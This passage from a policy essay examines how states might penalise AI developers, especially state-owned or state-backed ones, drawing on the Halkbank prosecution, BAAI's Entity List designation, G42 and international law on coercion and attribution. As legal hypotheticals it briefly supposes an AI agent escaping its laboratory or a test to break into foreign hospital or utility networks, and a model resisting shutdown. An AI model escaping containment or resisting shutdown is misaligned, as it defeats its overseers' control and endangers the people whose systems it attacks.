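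Weak trade ties don't guarantee safety from retaliation either. When Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name in 2021, only about 1% of Lithuanian exports went to China. China still blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts.

Small states can make punishing a developer more worthwhile by acting together. Thirty countries like the one above would together gain $90 million from the penalty. If the home state could impose only $1 billion of retaliation across the whole group, and had a 5% chance of doing so, the expected cost would be $50 million, and the joint threat would be believable. But each country would do even better by staying out while the other 29 punished the developer, so the group needs a rule that binds its members. The EU has one in the AI Act, under which the Commission fines a developer on behalf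 of all 27 countries. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since 2023, also allows a joint response when another country uses trade to pressure a member.

A small state that has to act alone still has less risky options. It can deny the developer government contracts, apply the same safety rules to every company regardless of nationality, or send its evidence to the home state's prosecutors. These measures would not do much to deter a large laboratory, but they give the home state little reason to retaliate.

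### Unlawful coercion or a refusal to deal

Home states usually defend their retaliation by arguing that the original penalty was illegal. Xinhua's *China opposes "secondary sanctions," urges U.S. to maintain stable trade ties* (2026) reports that China opposes secondary sanctions and all sanctions that lack "authorization from the United Nations and a basis in international law". *China issues first prohibition order to safeguard international trade order*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, argues that the United States violates the sovereign equality of states by enforcing its own laws on foreign companies, and cites the EU's blocking law as evidence that others agree.

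This view has a respectable legal basis. International law forbids states to coerce one another in matters that each may decide for itself. A 1970 UN General Assembly declaration extends this rule to economic measures meant to force a state to give up its sovereign rights. The Assembly regularly condemns "unilateral coercive measures", in recent years with roughly 120 to 130 votes in favour and a little over 50 against, mostly from Western countries. In October 2025 it called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba by 165 votes to 7. Many of the governments in these majorities also make a practical complaint that is hard to answer. Only a few states have a currency or a market big enough to punish foreign companies, so the practice lets those states write rules for everybody else.

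On the opposing view, a government that bars a company from its banks or a person from its territory is only refusing to deal with them, which any state may do unless it has promised otherwise. The International Court of Justice took much the same position in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had ended aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90% and imposed a trade embargo. The court did not regard these measures as a breach of the customary ban on intervention, though it found that the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries.

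General Assembly votes are not binding. They can help to show that a rule of customary law exists, but only if states also behave as though it did, and many don't. China sanctions American arms companies, and its October draft would let it punish foreign firms without waiting for another state to act first. Beijing describes most of its measures as replies to other states' wrongs, which is consistent with its position, but the draft is harder to reconcile with it. European governments impose their own sanctions and vote against the general resolutions, yet most vote against the Cuban embargo because it reaches their own companies.

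A state is on strong legal ground if it bars a foreign developer from its market and forbids its own citizens to supply the developer. Freezing property is easier to challenge, since the owner may have rights under an investment treaty or human rights law. The legal case is weakest for secondary sanctions, which make a bank in a third country choose between its own country's law and the sanctioning state's.

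The strength of a home state's objection also depends on the conduct. After *Corfu Channel*, a state can't plausibly claim a sovereign right to let its companies' agents break into foreign hospitals. It has a better claim when the conduct stays inside the laboratory, as when a model in California resists being shut down. A red-lines treaty could remove much of this argument by stating which measures members may take against one another's developers. Members would have consented to those measures in advance, but a government that didn't join could still call them coercion.

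## Developers owned or backed by a state

A government that owns part of a developer loses money when another state punishes the company, and it can usually influence what the company does. Ownership can also make a penalty harder to impose, because courts treat foreign states and their property differently from private firms.

### From government contracts to government laboratories

| State involvement | Example | The state's hold on the developer |
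|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | OpenAI, United States | The Department of War is a customer |
| Minority shareholding | Mistral, France | The state investment bank Bpifrance owns a stake |
| Special share | ByteDance, China | A state-backed firm took 1% of its main Beijing subsidiary in 2021, with a seat on the three-member board |
| State-funded institute | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, China | A ministry and the city government set it up |
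| Sovereign-fund company | Humain, Saudi Arabia | The Public Investment Fund founded and controls it |
| Government laboratory | Argonne National Laboratory, United States | The Department of Energy owns it and pays a University of Chicago company to run it |

A developer's ties to a state can change quickly. DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, most investors had to invest through a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and got no votes. Only a state-backed AI fund could invest directly with voting rights. A round of nearly $16 billion in October brought in some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, as The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported. Liang controlled 89.5% of the company before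 the first round, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada* (2026), and he put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into that round. The state fund therefore probably has a voice in DeepSeek but little power to overrule him.

The size of a state's shareholding in a developer is a poor guide to how much control the state has, however. In October 2026 China proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies. They would cover the core technology of any model that ranks among the world's top ten, or that has at least 2 trillion parameters and was trained on data the government considers important. Deploying such a model abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Officials could then decide whether Moonshot may run its largest model on a foreign company's servers, even though they own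 no part of Moonshot.

A foreign state can also own part of a developer. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, holds shares in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund holds shares in Anthropic. A European freeze on OpenAI's assets would therefore cost Abu Dhabi money, although OpenAI is mainly subject to American law.

### When a developer's act becomes the state's own

A private company's acts are not normally attributable to its home state, and state ownership alone does not change this. The International Law Commission (2001) lists the exceptions in its articles on state responsibility. Under Article 4, the acts of a state's organs are acts of the state. VKP's *Attribution of acts or omissions to the state* points out that a government cannot avoid this rule by denying official status to a body that in fact acts as one of its organs. If an agent escaped from a ministry's laboratory and broke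 into a foreign hospital's network, a court would probably treat the laboratory's conduct as the state's. Under Article 7, this would apply even if the staff had ignored their instructions.

Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and only while they are exercising it. The Commission's commentary, reproduced by IHRDA, an African human rights institute, gives the example of airlines with delegated powers over immigration. Such an airline acts for the state when it turns a passenger away at the border, but not when it overbooks a flight. A developer might come under Article 5 if the law let its model decide visa applications, but an accident in its research department would fall outside it.

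According to Bekker (2023), in *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, the UN's trade body counts a company as state-owned if the government has a controlling interest, which can be a significant minority stake. But the Commission explains in its commentary that the size of the stake does not decide whether the company's conduct is attributed to the state, and that a state-owned company is normally separate from its owner. The exception is when a state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result, for example by ordering its company to seize a competitor's property.

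Article 8 covers conduct that a person or group carries out on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held it responsible for its own support, but not for all the abuses the contras committed. Responsibility for those abuses would have required proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they took place, and the contras' general dependence on its support was not enough.

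In *Tadić* (1999), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control", to an armed group. The Commission noted that the tribunal was trying a person, not judging a state's responsibility, and the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test in 2007.

Suppose the state fund votes for a larger training budget at DeepSeek, and one of the company's agents later escapes from a test and disables an electric utility's computers in another country. The fund's money and votes resemble US support for the contras, so they would not make the break-in China's act. It would be China's act if officials had sent the agent into the network. Article 8 will almost never help a state harmed by an accident, because nobody will have directed the harmful conduct.

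China's draft export rules could weaken its defence in another way. If officials had reviewed the model before licensing its use abroad, Beijing could hardly claim to have known nothing about the model, and the affected state could argue more convincingly that China failed to take reasonable precautions.

Under Article 11, a government can also take on responsibility for an act by adopting it as its own, as Iran did when it endorsed the occupation of the American embassy. Defending a company does not go that far. In October 2026, for example, China's commerce ministry denied wrongdoing, insisting that Chinese AI companies had always been committed to safe and reliable services, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

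### The prosecution of Halkbank

A state-owned company can deny that it acts for its owner and still claim its owner's immunity from foreign courts. In October 2019, American prosecutors charged Halkbank, which the Turkish government controls, with helping Iran evade sanctions through a scheme that allegedly moved $20 billion in restricted funds. Halkbank pleaded not guilty and argued that it was immune from prosecution in American courts.

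The Supreme Court ruled on part of this argument in April 2023. A 1976 law, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, generally protects foreign states and their majority-owned companies from lawsuits, with exceptions such as commercial activity. The court held, by seven votes to two, that the law does not apply to criminal cases. It sent the case back to an appeals court to consider whether older, judge-made rules of immunity protected the bank. In October 2024 the appeals court ruled that they did not, because the charges concerned commercial activity. The Supreme Court let that ruling stand a year later, according to Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey's Halkbank* (2026).

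Prosecutors had now won the right to a trial, but it never took place. President Erdoğan had raised the case with President Trump at the White House in September 2025, and said the next month that Trump had told him the "Halkbank problem is finished for us", according to Daily Sabah's *US judge formally dismisses case against Turkish public lender Halkbank*. In March 2026 prosecutors and Halkbank signed an agreement to defer the prosecution. Cyprus Mail's *Turkey's Halkbank settles US criminal case over Iran sanctions violations* (2026) reported that the bank had to avoid transactions that benefit Iran and let an outsider review its compliance. Halkbank did not pay a penalty or admit wrongdoing.

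The Justice Department told the judge, Richard Berman, that Turkey had helped to negotiate the Gaza ceasefire and the release of hostages, according to Banking Dive. Berman asked the government to explain the deal after a group representing American victims of terrorism objected that the bank would pay nothing (Bloomberg Law's *US Deal With Halkbank Questioned by Judge, Terror Victim Group* (2026)). A Turkish affiliate of the accounting firm Ernst & Young carried out the review and found no violations. Prosecutors then asked Berman to dismiss the charges permanently, again citing the hostages and Gaza (Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026)), and he did so on 17 June. A conviction could have brought fines of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to Christensen (2026). Halkbank's chief executive thanked "our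 state and our nation" for their support (Tekin's *9-year US court case against Türkiye's Halkbank ends after court approval* (2026)).

Halkbank eventually got through diplomacy what the courts had refused it. The case also weakens the argument that criminal prosecutors resist political pressure better than civil regulators do. The argument may hold when a company lobbies for itself, but Halkbank belonged to a government whose help the president wanted.

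Mehmet Hakan Atilla, Halkbank's deputy general manager, fared worse than his employer. American agents arrested him while he was visiting New York in 2017, a jury convicted him, and a judge sentenced him to 32 months in prison. A few months after he returned home in 2019, the Turkish government made him head of the Istanbul stock exchange. His case suggests that executives of state-owned companies are easier to prosecute than the companies, though their government can partly compensate them afterward.

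Under the Halkbank ruling, a state-owned developer such as Humain probably could not claim immunity in the United States for selling access to its models. A government laboratory testing a military system would have a stronger claim, because private firms do not conduct defence policy. Its director might also claim immunity for official acts, which Atilla could not do because he was a commercial banker.

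### What a foreign state can seize

Even a state that wins its case may collect little. American courts can generally seize a foreign government's own property only if the government uses it for business in the United States. They cannot seize embassies, military equipment or most central bank reserves. A state-owned company's business assets are easier to seize, but normally only to pay that company's debts. An American court that fined Humain therefore could not normally take the Public Investment Fund's shares in Lucid, an American carmaker. Oxford Law Blogs' *Piercing the Sovereign Veil* (2021) compares this separation to the way a firm isolates its risks in separate legal entities.

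Courts make exceptions where the state runs the company as if it had no separate existence. In 2019 an appeals court let the Canadian mining firm Crystallex pursue shares belonging to Venezuela's state oil company to collect a debt owed by the Venezuelan government. Crystallex had shown that the government closely controlled the oil company, including its staff and daily decisions. An affected state would probably need comparable evidence to make a government pay its developer's fine.

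A government could therefore deliberately create Shavell's problem of the firm that cannot pay, by keeping its riskiest AI research and its foreign investments in separate companies.

Asset freezes partly avoid the problem, because a government can order one without going to court. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. By the end of 2025 they had not confiscated the money, partly for fear of breaching Russia's immunity. A state could freeze a sovereign fund in the same way, and under the American 50 percent rule the freeze would extend to many of the fund's companies. But freezing a whole fund would be a disproportionate response to an accident at one developer.

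### The listing of the Beijing Academy

In 2018, China's science ministry and the Beijing city government announced the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a laboratory with academic and corporate partners (DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020)). The United States put it on the Entity List in March 2025. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BAAI had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". The notice concerns the academy's conduct and does not mention who founded or funded it.

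On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a press release, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities*, about all 80 organisations it was listing. The first stated aim was to restrict the Chinese Communist Party's ability to acquire high-performance computing for military use. So American officials themselves presented the listings partly as a measure against China's rulers.

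BAAI called itself a private non-profit research institution and said the decision to add it to the US Entity List had no factual basis, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). It also pointed to its published research and its participation in international AI safety dialogues (Cheng, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, 2025). Three months later, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) listed BAAI among four research institutions the city had established. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a Chinese organisation can register as a private non-profit and still depend on public money. But together they make it hard to present a penalty on BAAI as a dispute between Washington and a private laboratory.

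In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) describes artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, as a top priority in the Party's increasingly centralised technology planning. State-backed institutes have been part of that effort since BAAI's founding, and a second one opened in Beijing in 2020. Chinese officials who see these institutes as instruments of national strategy will take a listing as an attack on that strategy.

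But Beijing reacts in much the same way on behalf of private firms. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of companies that it believes help China's military. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of ignoring the understanding between Trump and Xi, according to National Herald's *China protests US decision to add BYD, Alibaba and Baidu*. The ministry appealed to the leaders' consensus again in October, over Zhisuan and MiraclePlus. So Beijing would probably have reacted almost as strongly if BAAI had been a private laboratory of the same importance.

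The Pentagon's list also shows a weakness of penalties based on a company's connections. The Defense Department may no longer contract directly with the listed companies, and from 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties either (Prothom Alo's *BYD, Baidu, Alibaba, other tech giants are aiding China's military*). A developer listed for its links to the state cannot get off the list by testing more carefully. The BAAI notice at least named conduct that the academy could stop.

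The listing also made work on red lines harder. In March 2024 BAAI had co-hosted a meeting in Beijing at which Chinese and Western scientists called for a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The listing does not forbid Americans to attend such meetings, but universities and companies with cautious lawyers may stay away.

### Does the state make good the loss?

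Some people argue that punishing a state-backed developer is pointless because the state will cover its losses. In December 2022 the United States put the memory-chip maker YMTC on the Entity List, and within a few months state investors, including China's national chip fund, had put about $7 billion into the company. Exame reports that companies the fund invests in have also tended to gain regulatory protection and customers close to the state. Ahn and Ludema found that strategic Russian firms lost less than others under sanctions, which also supports the argument. But China was already spending heavily on chips, so YMTC might have received much of the money anyway, and there seems to be no good measure of how much governments have paid AI developers after foreign penalties.

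Even modest compensation from a government can remove a developer's financial reason to take precautions. In the earlier example, where the developer stood to lose $2 billion, a $50 million precaution saved it $60 million. If its government covered more than a sixth of the loss, the precaution would cost the developer more than it saved. The government would be providing free insurance without checking how carefully the developer behaved, and Shavell's insured firm takes no care under the same arrangement.

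A government can pay a developer's fine within a week, but it can't quickly build factories to make substitutes for Nvidia's chips or recover the time lost to a delayed release. Moonshot has been trying to rent computing power in Europe because the capacity available in China could not replace what it would lose under the new American rule, according to a source in The Business Times. Its next flagship model could slip to around the middle of 2027. Paul Triolo told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training.

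Others argue that punishing a state-backed developer is more useful, because the state bears the cost without anyone having to accuse it. This is partly right, because the compensation that weakens the threat to managers also shifts the penalty to the state. If a government owns a developer outright, or reimburses it in full, the whole $2 billion comes out of public funds. The government would then gain from the $50 million precaution even if the managers did not, and if it owned the developer, it could order them to take it.

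However, a government might not bother to act. The Public Investment Fund manages more than $900 billion, so a loss of $2 billion would be about 0.2% of its assets. A government may also accept such losses to keep up in AI. After the Halkbank case, punishing a state-owned company also seems unlikely to avoid a confrontation with its government. The case hurt Turkey for years, and Erdoğan responded by calling the prosecution unlawful and asking Trump to end it.

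The threat worked better against G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose shareholders include a sovereign fund and whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. G42 needed Nvidia chips, whose export the United States controls. In December 2023 its chief executive said that it would phase out Chinese equipment. The next month the chairman of a US congressional committee asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List, and by February the company had reportedly sold its investments in China. The Commerce Department did not list G42, and has since allowed the UAE's government and certain companies to receive advanced chips there without licences (Bureau of Industry and Security).

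G42 gave up some suppliers and investments, which is easier to arrange and check than safe containment of AI agents. But the case suggests that a state-backed developer will respond to pressure if its government needs something only the punishing state can supply. The UAE had no good substitute for American chips, and the company and the government had the same reason to give way. Turkey, by contrast, could offer help in Gaza in return for leniency, and China can withhold rare earths. Governments with such leverage can use it to protect a developer they own, and they are likely to find that easier than making the developer more careful.
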